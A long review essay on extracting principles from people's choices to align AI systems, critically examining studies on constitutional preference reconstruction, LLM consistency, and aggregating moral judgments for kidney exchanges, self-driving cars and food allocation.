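Findeis and colleagues tested some suspicious principles on 7,490 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, many of them about values or controversial topics. A principle that favours overly long answers applied to 96.9% of the comparisons and was right in 57.7% of those. One that favours numbered lists applied to 17.7% and was right in 71.6% of those. The formula ranks the length principle higher, with a score of about 1,120 against about 570 for the list principle. But in a vote weighted by accuracy, the list principle would count about three times as much as the length principle whenever both applied. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to which principle to follow when two disagree, though it is a sensible way to choose which principles to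 keep.

### How much a short list recovers

The table compares a language model that simply picks the better answer with the same model using an extracted list.

| Preferences to reconstruct | Without a list | With a list |
|---|---|---|
| Invented (cats over dogs, green over blue, lemon over raspberry) | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Real ratings from AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| The same ratings with every answer reversed | 26.9% | 66.4% |

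The invented preferences are a check that the procedure works at all, because the researchers knew the three true principles and tested the lists on the same 30 comparisons that produced them. For AlpacaEval, they extracted each list from 65 comparisons and tested it on 65 others.

On the real ratings, the model scored 68.5% with the list and 72.6% without it. The 68.5% is weak evidence that the list describes what the raters wanted, because language models have already learned what people usually like in an answer, and the model's own preferences could have produced most of that score. The reversed ratings are a better test, since the list has to overcome those preferences. It did so with GPT-4o, which scored 66.4%, but GPT-3.5-Turbo scored only 39.5% with lists that GPT-4o had extracted. Even GPT-4o's score was below the 72.3% that the researchers got by reversing the answers it gave without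 a list.

The same problem would arise with moral dilemmas, so anyone who extracts principles from choices in those dilemmas should also report how well the model predicts the choices when given no principles.

When Findeis and colleagues skipped the testing step and picked principles at random from the deduplicated proposals, agreement fell from 66.4% to 40.8% on the reversed ratings and from 86.7% to 51.7% on the invented preferences. A language model's guess about why someone made a choice is evidently unreliable until someone tests it against other choices.

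Findeis and colleagues also extracted lists for two individual users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each user's own list improved the accuracy of the predictions, from 83.3% to 93.1% for one and from 88.9% to 94.4% for the other. But the two people had made only 12 and 9 choices, so the average improvement over six runs was about one extra correct answer for the first and half an answer for the second. There were too few choices to hold any back for testing, so the result shows that personal lists are possible but gives little evidence of how accurate they would be.

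### The same list can produce different decisions

A plain list of principles has no rule for resolving conflicts between them, so the language model that reads it resolves them in a way nobody can inspect. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how much this step matters. They used six language models to extract lists of 30 principles from three sets of chatbot comparisons, giving 18 combinations. They then kept each list fixed and changed only the method for turning its principles into a decision.

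To refine the principles, another version of the method discards weak proposals early and has a language model rewrite mediocre ones after seeing cases where they failed. The table shows average agreement with people's choices on comparisons held back for testing.

| Method of deciding | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the list | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
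| The most accurate principle that applies | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Many small decision trees combined | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| One decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With the original principles, the language model and the majority vote chose the same answer on only 73.4% of comparisons. Each comparison had two options, so whenever the two methods disagreed, exactly one of them matched the respondent. The language model alone must therefore have matched the respondent on about 15% of all comparisons, and the vote alone on about 11%. With refined principles, the two methods agreed with people at rates within one percentage point of each other, but they still disagreed with each other on 21.6% of comparisons. Steed and Williams' two forests for self-driving cars could also agree with people at similar rates while often disagreeing with each other.

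Clifford and colleagues offer an explanation for the single tree's poor results, proving that a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints to copy a majority vote among d principles exactly, when d is odd. For 29 principles, that is 16,384. A tree that checks the principles in a fixed order and stops at the first one that applies needs only 2d + 1 endpoints, or 59. A tree small enough to read is therefore well suited to people who decide this way, but not to people who tally the principles on each side.

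### What makes a principle good

The coverage and accuracy of individual principles are poor predictors of how well a whole list performs. We calculate from the full results that refinement raised the selected principles' average coverage on test data from 17% to 50% and their average accuracy from 60% to 62%. Performance rose by four points with majority vote but by only one with the language model. The language model had probably been filling gaps in the original lists with its own preferences, so the better principles added little.

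Training accuracy can greatly overstate how good narrow principles are. In one combination, the typical principle voted on about two of the 520 training comparisons and was right both times. The 30 selected principles averaged 88% accuracy in training but 59% in testing, and at least half of them voted on almost none of the test comparisons. Most would have failed Findeis and colleagues' 10% cut-off, but Clifford and colleagues selected principles by adding whichever one most improved the majority vote on the training data. Their other lists included principles about hashtags and cashflow advice, which probably reflect particular conversations rather than general preferences.

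Refinement avoids such oddities partly by adding exceptions. One refined principle favours the most correct and complete information "unless excessive detail obscures accuracy". Raters would probably agree with that, but someone still has to decide when detail becomes excessive.

### The reader changes the rule

Language models can interpret the same English principle differently, whereas a labelling function written as code returns the same vote whoever runs it. To measure how consistently models apply principles, Clifford and colleagues gave the same principles and comparisons to all six language models. Pairs of models agreed 82.8% of the time on whether an original principle applied. When both models judged that it applied, they agreed 72.2% of the time on which answer it favoured, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips.

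Clifford and colleagues take this as evidence that the models understand the principles differently, but that is only part of the explanation. When the researchers reran a model on the same material, its votes differed from the earlier ones 19.5% of the time, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. Two different models disagreed on 27.8% of votes, so about 70% of the disagreement between models could be ordinary inconsistency. The weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, also lowered the average agreement. Pairs that included it agreed on 66% of votes, compared with 75% for the other pairs.

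Both kinds of disagreement are a problem for someone affected by a decision. If the principle were "favour the patient whose family depends on them most", a patient could be denied a kidney because the hospital had changed its software, or because the same software gave a different answer when run again. Refinement didn't help much. Agreement between models on the votes rose by less than a point, and agreement on whether a principle applied fell by about two points.

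### Different lists, equal scores

Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several lists may reconstruct the same choices equally well, and Clifford and colleagues found an example in the PRISM data. A list extracted by DeepSeek v3.1 matched 65.7% of the test choices, and one extracted by GPT-4o-mini matched 66.0%. Several of the leading principles in the DeepSeek list were about relationships and understanding the user's concern, while those in the GPT-4o-mini list included inviting the user to elaborate and giving practical advice.

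The example is less decisive than it looks. Each score came from a language model reading the list, and the models' own preferences may have contributed most of the agreement. Under majority vote, where those preferences have less influence, the first list scored 65.2% and the second 60.8%. With 400 test comparisons, the gap could be due to chance. The published comparison has no score for a language model without a list, which would have shown how much each list added.

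The choice of comparisons can also make a misleading principle score well. Findeis and colleagues wanted to know why people born in one region tended to like answers from a model called Mistral-7b. They extracted principles from 30 comparisons in which these people had preferred Mistral-7b's answer to another model's, and the resulting lists suggested that these people liked concise answers. But because Mistral-7b won every comparison, any feature that set its answers apart would have fitted the data. If its answers were usually shorter, "choose the shorter answer" would score well even if people liked them for some other reason. Findeis and colleagues warn that someone could pick whichever explanation of a group's preferences suited their prejudices.

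### Reconstructing choices and being endorsed

A principle can help reconstruct people's choices without being one they would accept, so finding out whether they endorse it requires asking them. For example, a principle favouring overly long answers matched raters' choices more often than not, but few raters would say they want such answers. They may have wanted more information, which tends to take more words, or length may have impressed them without their noticing.

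*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) argues that people's own reasons should be used earlier, when the principles are extracted. In one example, a user tells a chatbot about "a flurk in my glooben". One reply is short and asks the user to rephrase the concern in English, and the other is longer and asks what the two words mean. The rater preferred the second reply and wrote that the first seemed snarky and dismissive. A language model that saw only the preference might conclude that the rater wanted more detail.

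Grounded Constitutional AI draws its final list of principles from two sources, taking five from each. The first is a set of chatbot comparisons in which raters explained their choices. A language model rewrites each explanation as a general principle, and a program groups similar principles, summarises each group and tests the summaries against the raters' choices. The second source is the PRISM survey, in which people described the values AI should follow before they compared any answers. The program can't score these statements against choices, so it favours groups of statements with very similar meanings.

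Bell and colleagues compared this list with one that Inverse Constitutional AI extracted from the same chatbot comparisons, without the explanations or the survey statements. They recruited 101 people online, and 51 of them judged the two lists side by side.

| Question about the whole lists | Preferred the grounded list | Preferred the inverse list | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which would you prefer personally? | 41 | 10 | 0 |
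| Which should govern AI for the US population? | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Which has the better moral grounding? | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| Which could a diverse community accept? | 25 | 10 | 16 |

Of the 51 people who compared the lists, 41 preferred the grounded one, which suggests that between about 68% and 89% of similar people would too. The other 50 participants, who rated single principles without seeing the lists, showed no such preference. On a five-point scale, their average personal agreement was 4.57 for principles from the inverse list and 4.44 for principles from the grounded list. All nine average ratings were slightly higher for the inverse list. Bell and colleagues count one of these differences as statistically significant, but by their published intervals, the differences for fairness and resistance to distortion both are.

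Bell and colleagues conclude that a list is more than the sum of its parts, but a simpler explanation is that people who read one principle at a time can't see what the list leaves out. The inverse list consists of advice that hardly anyone would reject, such as answering clearly and using paragraphs. Only the grounded list mentions accuracy, harm or bias. Participants who saw both lists noticed this difference, and 19 of the 51 gave factual accuracy as a reason for their personal preference. All 70 comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness came with a preference for the grounded list.

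The grounded list had two advantages over the inverse list, the raters' explanations and the survey statements, and the survey statements may account for most of the result. Words related to fairness appeared in 11.5% of the survey statements but only 0.7% of the raters' explanations. The survey therefore doesn't show that raters' explanations produce better principles. Adding five survey principles to the inverse list and repeating the comparison would separate the two effects.

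Fairness is absent from the inverse list. Chatbots already avoid most offensive replies, so raters seldom have to choose between a fair answer and an unfair one. No procedure can extract a principle from choices in which the relevant feature never varies. Moral surveys can have the same limitation, as the kidney survey did with dependents. People would have to state such principles directly.

The survey participants were also not the people whose choices and statements produced the lists. Their answers can show whether a list appeals to members of the public like them, but not whether it represents the original raters. Bell and colleagues treat the grounded list as a set of candidate principles that the people affected should discuss and ratify.

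### Rules drawn from a conversation

A language model can also check its guesses with the person who made the choices. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a system that does this and tested it on moral choices in Moral Machine dilemmas. Each participant judged a few varied dilemmas and explained the judgments. The system then guessed which features had mattered to them and suggested others they might consider, and the participant responded to both. Finally, it asked about the dilemma where its prediction was least certain. A language model read the whole conversation and predicted the person's other choices.

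Nine people from one university took part. The predictions were right 65% of the time on average, compared with 53% for a baseline language model that received examples and explanations but no reflective dialogue. The 95% interval for the difference was 4 to 27 points (p = 0.05).

Nine people are enough to show that the system can work for some participants, but too few to estimate how much it would help other people. Each person's score is based on 20 test dilemmas, so the 12-point difference is about 22 extra correct predictions out of 180. The interval extends much further above 12 than below it, which suggests that one or two people gained far more than the rest. The participants were aged 18 to 33 and mostly shared the same concerns. Eight of the nine considered the number of deaths, and eight considered whether pedestrians were obeying traffic rules.

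The baseline was also weak, since guessing would score about 50%. A small neural network trained on 30 of each person's own choices reached 79%, and one trained on everyone's choices reached 77%. Blair and colleagues point out that their system needed only about six examples per person. But the conversation took more than 18 minutes on average, while participants labelled 50 dilemmas in about 12 minutes. At that pace, a person could label 30 dilemmas in about seven minutes, which would be enough to train a more accurate model. The system ran on GPT-3.5, so a current language model might make much better use of the conversation.

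The dialogue did better in a second study, where 21 people judged whether a simulated farm worker was behaving respectfully. They disagreed more about respect than the other group did about cars. On a score that gives equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases, the dialogue system averaged 68%, compared with 59% both for its baseline and for networks trained on 30 of each person's own judgments. A network trained on everyone's judgments did no better than guessing. Conversation may therefore be most useful when people mean different things by the same word. A short list of shared principles would also represent people worst in those cases.

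Some participants changed their definition of respect during the conversation, partly because of features the system suggested. They labelled the test cases afterwards, so some of the system's success may come from predicting views it had helped form. Blair and colleagues regard reflection as a way for people to work out what they value. A designer who agrees would still need to check that different suggestions don't lead the same person to different rules, for example by giving two groups different suggestions and comparing their later choices.

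## From agreement to decisions: simulated and deployed systems

Two rules that match survey respondents equally often can treat real patients very differently, because researchers choose the mix of survey questions in advance, while an allocation system has to decide between whichever patients are waiting.

### One pair of patients, two waiting lists

The age-first lexicographic rule and the additive rule with popularity weights give different results for only one pair of patients in the kidney survey. The age-first rule picks a young heavy drinker with skin cancer over an old light drinker without it, and the additive rule does the reverse. Respondents split 151 to 138 on this pair, so the two rules match their choices about equally often.

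How often the rules would disagree in a hospital depends on who needs a kidney. Suppose two patients arrive at random from a large pool. If a share *a* of the pool are young heavy drinkers with cancer and a share *b* are old light drinkers without it, the rules disagree with probability 2ab. With ten patients waiting for one kidney, the rules disagree only if both kinds of patient are present and nobody ranks above them. Both rules put the other three kinds of young patient higher. If those make up a share *t* of the pool, the probability of disagreement is:

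(1 − t)¹⁰ − (1 − t − a)¹⁰ − (1 − t − b)¹⁰ + (1 − t − a − b)¹⁰

The table applies these formulas to two invented pools.

| | Pool 1 | Pool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Young heavy drinkers with cancer | 2% | 30% |
| Old light drinkers without cancer | 10% | 40% |
| Other young patients | 50% | 10% |
| Other old patients | 38% | 20% |
| Rules disagree, two patients waiting | 0.4% | 24% |
| Rules disagree, ten patients waiting | 0.03% | 34% |

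In the first pool, the choice of rule would make hardly any noticeable difference. In the second, the rules disagree on about a quarter of decisions between two patients. But if people judged these patients as the survey respondents did, one rule would agree with them only 1.1 points more often than the other, because people are almost evenly divided on the pair where the rules disagree.

All the disagreements are also in the same direction. With ten patients waiting in the second pool, the age-first rule gives 34% of the kidneys to young heavy drinkers with cancer and 0.6% to old light drinkers without cancer. The additive rule gives these groups 0.1% and 35%, respectively.

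### Scores as tie-breakers in a kidney exchange

Freedman and colleagues tested their survey scores in a more complicated setting, a simulated kidney exchange. Each patient joins the exchange with a donor who is willing to give them a kidney but medically incompatible. The exchange looks for swaps, in which two patients each receive a kidney from the other's donor. Longer cycles of three or four patient-donor pairs are also possible. Surgeons must perform all the transplants in a cycle at the same time, so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney.

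The program solves the matching problem twice. It first finds Q, the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney, ignoring the scores. It then looks for the best way of helping that many people:

maximise the sum of the matched patients' scores, with at least Q patients matched

Suppose one patient has blood type A and a type B donor, and two others each have blood type B and a type A donor. Only one of the two type B patients can swap with the type A patient, and the scores determine which. But if the choice is between a three-way swap and a two-way swap, the three-way swap is chosen regardless of the scores, even if the two-way swap would include the patient whom respondents most favoured.

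Freedman and colleagues ran 20 simulations of five years each, with pairs joining and leaving daily and half of the planned transplants falling through. About 62% of pairs found a match whether or not the program used the scores. Without scores, the match rate was about the same for every type of patient, but with them, patients of the top-ranked type were matched nearly twice as often as those of the bottom-ranked type. The three types that clearly gained were all young, and the three that clearly lost were all old. The two types that separate the lexicographic rule from the additive one are in the middle of the ranking.

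Nearly all of the change affected pairs with hard-to-match blood types, in which the patient has type O, the donor has type AB, or both. Other pairs usually found a match anyway. The choice between two rules therefore matters most to patients with few chances of a transplant.

The matches hardly changed when Freedman and colleagues replaced the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order (from 1 for the best-ranked type down to 0.993 for the worst). But the two sets of scores can lead to different choices. If the program must choose between matching one patient of the best type with one of the worst and matching two of the second-best type, the first option has the higher total with the original scores (1.003 against 0.473), and the second has the higher total with the nearly equal ones (1.998 against 1.993). Such conflicts must have been rare or have cancelled out. The published results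 give only totals for each type, so we can't tell whether the same individuals received kidneys with both sets of scores.

The sizes are hard to justify, so it is reassuring that they mattered so little. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, point out that even if people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, saving the young one isn't necessarily worth nine times as much. Freedman and colleagues make the same point about their own top two scores.

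The simulation compared using survey scores with using no priorities, but most working exchanges already use priority weights. Freedman and colleagues report that committees set these weights, often in an ad hoc and opaque way. The simulation did not test how outcomes would change if survey scores replaced a committee's weights, which an exchange considering the scores would need to know.

### Turning 1.3 million models into one

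Freedman and colleagues pooled everyone's choices before fitting a model. Noothigattu and colleagues instead fitted a model to each person and then combined the models. Their system for self-driving cars has four steps:

1. **Collect.** They took 18.3 million Moral Machine choices by 1.3 million visitors, or about 14 each.
2. **Learn.** They fitted an additive model to each visitor's choices, with weights for 23 features of an outcome.
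3. **Summarise.** They averaged the weights across all visitors.
4. **Decide.** In a new dilemma, the car scores each option with the average weights and takes the highest.

For a visitor with weights β, the probability of choosing outcome x over outcome z is Φ(β·(x − z)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one. The third step is needed for speed, because a car about to crash does not have time to evaluate 1.3 million models.

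Voting rules can give different winners from the same votes, so a designer would normally have to defend the choice of rule. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that their system avoids this problem. The average model describes a population of imaginary voters, and every common voting rule, including the Borda count, would rank the option with the highest average score first or tied for first. The rules agree because the imaginary voters differ only by random noise around a single set of weights. If the real population contained two camps with opposite priorities, averaging would remove that division from the model.

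The system's reported accuracy is 98.2% for dilemmas with two options, falling to 95.1% with ten. These figures measure only the averaging step. On 3,000 test dilemmas, the researchers compared the average model's choice with the winner of a Borda count over rankings sampled from the individual models. A score of 98.2% therefore means that averaging the models lost little, and it would be just as high if the individual models described their visitors badly. It can't be compared with the 66.8% that Steed and Williams reported, which is the share of real choices their rules matched.

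The models of individual visitors may well have been poor, because each visitor gave only about 14 answers from which to estimate 23 weights. In a simulation with 20 voters, ten features and five options, models picked the right group winner 84.3% of the time when fitted to 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4% of the time when fitted to 100. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge the shortage of answers and point to *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, which eased the problem by assuming that people's weights vary around a group average.

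The shortage of answers could also give some visitors more influence than others. When a visitor gives fewer answers than the model has weights, some set of weights usually fits all of them, and doubling every weight fits them even better, so the answers alone can't determine how large the weights should be. If one person's fitted weights are twice as large as another's, they count twice as much in the average, even if neither person cares more about the outcome.

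### When the predicted votes are wrong

A smaller group with more time can keep the individual models and use them to predict each member's vote on every decision. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) studied this approach for a charity that distributes donated food. For each donation, the charity must choose a recipient from hundreds of organisations, such as food pantries. The voters are donors, recipient organisations, volunteers and the charity's employees. Each answered roughly 100 pairwise comparisons describing the donation and seven features of each recipient, such as its distance from the donor and when it last received food.

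The charity is 412 Food Rescue in Pittsburgh, and Lee and others described the project, WeBuildAI, in 2019. It comes much closer to the participation by affected users that Steed and Williams proposed than the kidney or self-driving car experiments do, because a few dozen people who know the work answered questions about decisions that would affect them. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, some of whom worked on both projects, the participants answered thoughtfully, and the resulting models predicted pairwise choices with about 90% accuracy.

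Whether 90% accuracy is enough depends on how divided the voters are. Suppose 60% of them prefer recipient A to recipient B, and every model has the same 10% chance of error. On average, the models will give A 58% of the votes (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). With thousands of voters, A would almost certainly still win. With 30 voters, the models would pick the wrong recipient about 8% of the time, if a coin flip settles ties. If 80% of the 30 preferred A, the models would almost never pick the wrong one.

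Errors are unlikely to be this even, because a model finds it harder to order two options that a voter ranks close together. Kahng and colleagues represent this with a Mallows model, which assumes that each voter has a true ranking and that the predicted ranking is a noisy copy:

P(predicted ranking) is proportional to φ^d

Here d is the number of pairs that the prediction puts in the wrong order, and φ is a number between 0 and 1, with higher values meaning more errors. Neighbours in the true ranking often swap places, but options far apart rarely do.

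Under this model, Kahng and colleagues prove that the Borda count, which here gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it, is robust to prediction errors. The probability that a prediction moves an option up by at least s places is at most φ^s / (1 − φ), and the same limit applies to moving it down, so large errors by a single model are rare. An option's average score can move by s only if many models err in the same direction, and the probability of that falls exponentially with the number of voters. If one option truly leads another by 2s points on average, their order can reverse only if the first falls by at least s or the second rises by at least s. Both are very unlikely with a moderate lead and enough voters.

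The proof assumes that the models make mistakes independently. If all of them lacked the same feature, such as whether a pantry has a refrigerator, they would make similar errors and adding more voters would not help.

Kahng and colleagues also prove that a large family of other voting rules lacks this protection. These rules follow the majority on every pair of options whenever the majorities form one consistent ranking. An invented example suggests how they can fail. Suppose 60% of voters rank pantry X directly above pantry Y, and the other 40% rank Y first and X last out of ten. Suppose also that the models order adjacent options correctly only 70% of the time. Under a Mallows model, they would still place a voter's first choice above the fourth about 88% of the time, which is close to the accuracy of the food models. The predicted vote for X falls to about 42% (0.6 × 0.7), while the models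 almost always predict correctly for the voters who put Y first and X last. Y wins despite the true majority for X, and adding more voters makes this wrong result more certain.

The Borda count is robust here in the sense that it picks Y over X from either the predicted or the true rankings, because Y leads by an average of three points (0.4 × 9 − 0.6 × 1). But most voters preferred X, and the theorem doesn't establish whether a minority's strong preference should outweigh the majority's slight one, so a designer still has to decide. With only two options, the designer doesn't face this choice, because the Borda count and majority vote always pick the same winner.

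Another weakness of the Borda count is that removing some options can reverse the order of two others. In an example from Noothigattu and colleagues, half the voters rank five options in the order x, u, v, y, w, and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. Counting one voter from each half, x beats y by six points to five. If u and v drop out, y beats x by three points to two, although nobody has changed their mind. For a food charity, whether one pantry gets the food ahead of another could therefore depend on whether two others are open that day. Averaging the weights first avoids this, because each option's score then depends only on its own features.

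### What a minority gets

Averaging has a cost for people with unusual views. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed the averaging step of the voting system with a population of two groups. Everybody within a group has the same weights, which form an arrow of length one pointing in some direction. If new cases are equally likely to differ in any direction, two sets of weights choose alike with probability:

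agreement = 1 − (angle between the arrows) / 180°

When the two groups' arrows are at a right angle, the groups therefore disagree on half of all cases. The average arrow lies between the two but closer to the majority's, and its position determines how many of the disputed cases each group wins. The following figures are for a minority of 30%.

| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputed cases the minority wins |
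|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% |
| 60° | 33% | 28.3% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% |
| 120° | 67% | 21.1% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |

Under averaging, the minority always wins less than its 30% share, and it wins least when the groups disagree most. This is a fair criticism if the standard is proportionality. But the minority still does better than under ordinary majority voting, where the majority would win every dispute if the two groups voted on each two-option case separately.

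The kidney rules show the same effect on a small scale. People who rank age first, then drinking, then health disagree with people who rank drinking first, then age, then health on four of the 28 pairs. If a hospital applied the age-first rule to everyone, it would decide all four pairs against the preferences of people who put drinking first. The additive rule would decide one of the four in their favor, the pair that produced the disagreements in the two invented pools. Choosing between these rules therefore partly means deciding whether people with less common priorities should ever get their way.

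These calculations assume honest answers. Feffer and colleagues also considered groups that misreport their weights to pull the average towards their own views. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate in the opposite direction by just enough to make the average match its true preferences. If a 30% minority's arrow is at a right angle to the majority's, the majority needs to shift its reported arrow by about 25°, and the minority then can't do better than answer honestly. In any stable outcome, where neither group would change its report, the majority wins every disputed case. No stable outcome exists when the groups are almost opposed, which for a 30% minority means an angle of about 155° or more.

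Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to answer strategically, since no car was going to act on their answers. People connected with a food charity might have a reason, because their answers affect where the food goes. In the analysis, people report their weights directly. Pairwise comparisons are harder to manipulate, but a recipient could still learn to favour whatever features its own organisation has.

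Feffer and colleagues looked at two alternatives. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie in their two-group setting, but the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Picking one person at random and following their preferences gives a 30% minority its way 30% of the time on average, and nobody gains by lying. But economists have called this method unattractive because it leaves a lot to chance and ignores everyone except the person picked. Few patients would accept being denied a kidney because of a random draw. Feffer and colleagues conclude that a better formula won't be enough and that people with conflicting values also need ways to debate them.

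No method of combining votes protects people whom most voters undervalue. Kim and colleagues give the example of a racial or ethnic minority in their critique of the Moral Machine.

### Agreeing on what to rule out

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) take a different approach to disagreement. They ask which options a society should accept at all and leave the choice among them for later. Each voter ranks the options and marks the ones they approve of. The outcome can be any number of acceptable options, including none.

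The obvious standard, accepting whatever at least half the voters approve, gives a minority no protection against an option that all its members find terrible. Dong and colleagues therefore study a veto power that grows with a group's size. A group that makes up a share g of the voters can block an option if all its members disapprove of it and all prefer the same alternatives to it, provided those alternatives make up more than 1 − g of all the options. For example, a group of 20% would have to agree that more than 80% of the options are better.

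This veto has the opposite fault. An option that hardly anyone approves of can pass if its opponents don't agree on enough better ones. Dong and colleagues' preferred version compares the blocking group's size with the number of people who approve of the option, instead of with the whole population. If the other 80% all approve, a group of 20% must now prefer more than 75% of the options (1 − 20/80) to this one to block it. A majority that disapproves of an option can always block it.

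They tested these standards in simulated elections, some based on moral preference data. In the Moral Machine elections, the voters were 137 countries, each with one set of weights fitted to the choices of website visitors from that country, and the options were 100 randomly generated policies. In the kidney elections, the voters were 301 people who had reported how much weight they gave to eight patient features, and the options were 100 randomly generated patients. They ran 60 elections of each kind.

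| Standard | Accepts an option that a minority could block under the proportional veto | Accepts an option without majority approval |
|---|---|---|
| Majority approval | 37 kidney, 0 Moral Machine | none |
| Proportional veto | none | all 60 of each |
| Preferred version | none | none |

The zero for majority approval in the Moral Machine elections is weak evidence that minorities would be safe. Each country has a single vote, so a minority here means a group of countries. Fitting one set of weights to all of a country's visitors hid any disagreement among them, while the kidney elections kept each person's weights separate. This may partly explain why the two results differ so much, although the features and the definition of approval also differed.

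The voters' approvals were also calculated, without anyone asking them what they would accept. In the kidney elections, a voter counted as approving of a patient if the patient's weighted score was above zero. In half of the Moral Machine elections, each country approved of a fixed share of the policies, from 20% to 40%. A person who prefers younger patients may still think that every patient should be eligible, but a formula based on their preferences can't show this.

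The kidney elections also show that protecting a minority of voters does not necessarily protect a minority of patients, because the options voters can block are patients. If 30% of voters ranked the same patients lowest and disapproved of them all, the proportional veto would let those voters rule out almost 30% of the patients, whatever everyone else thought.
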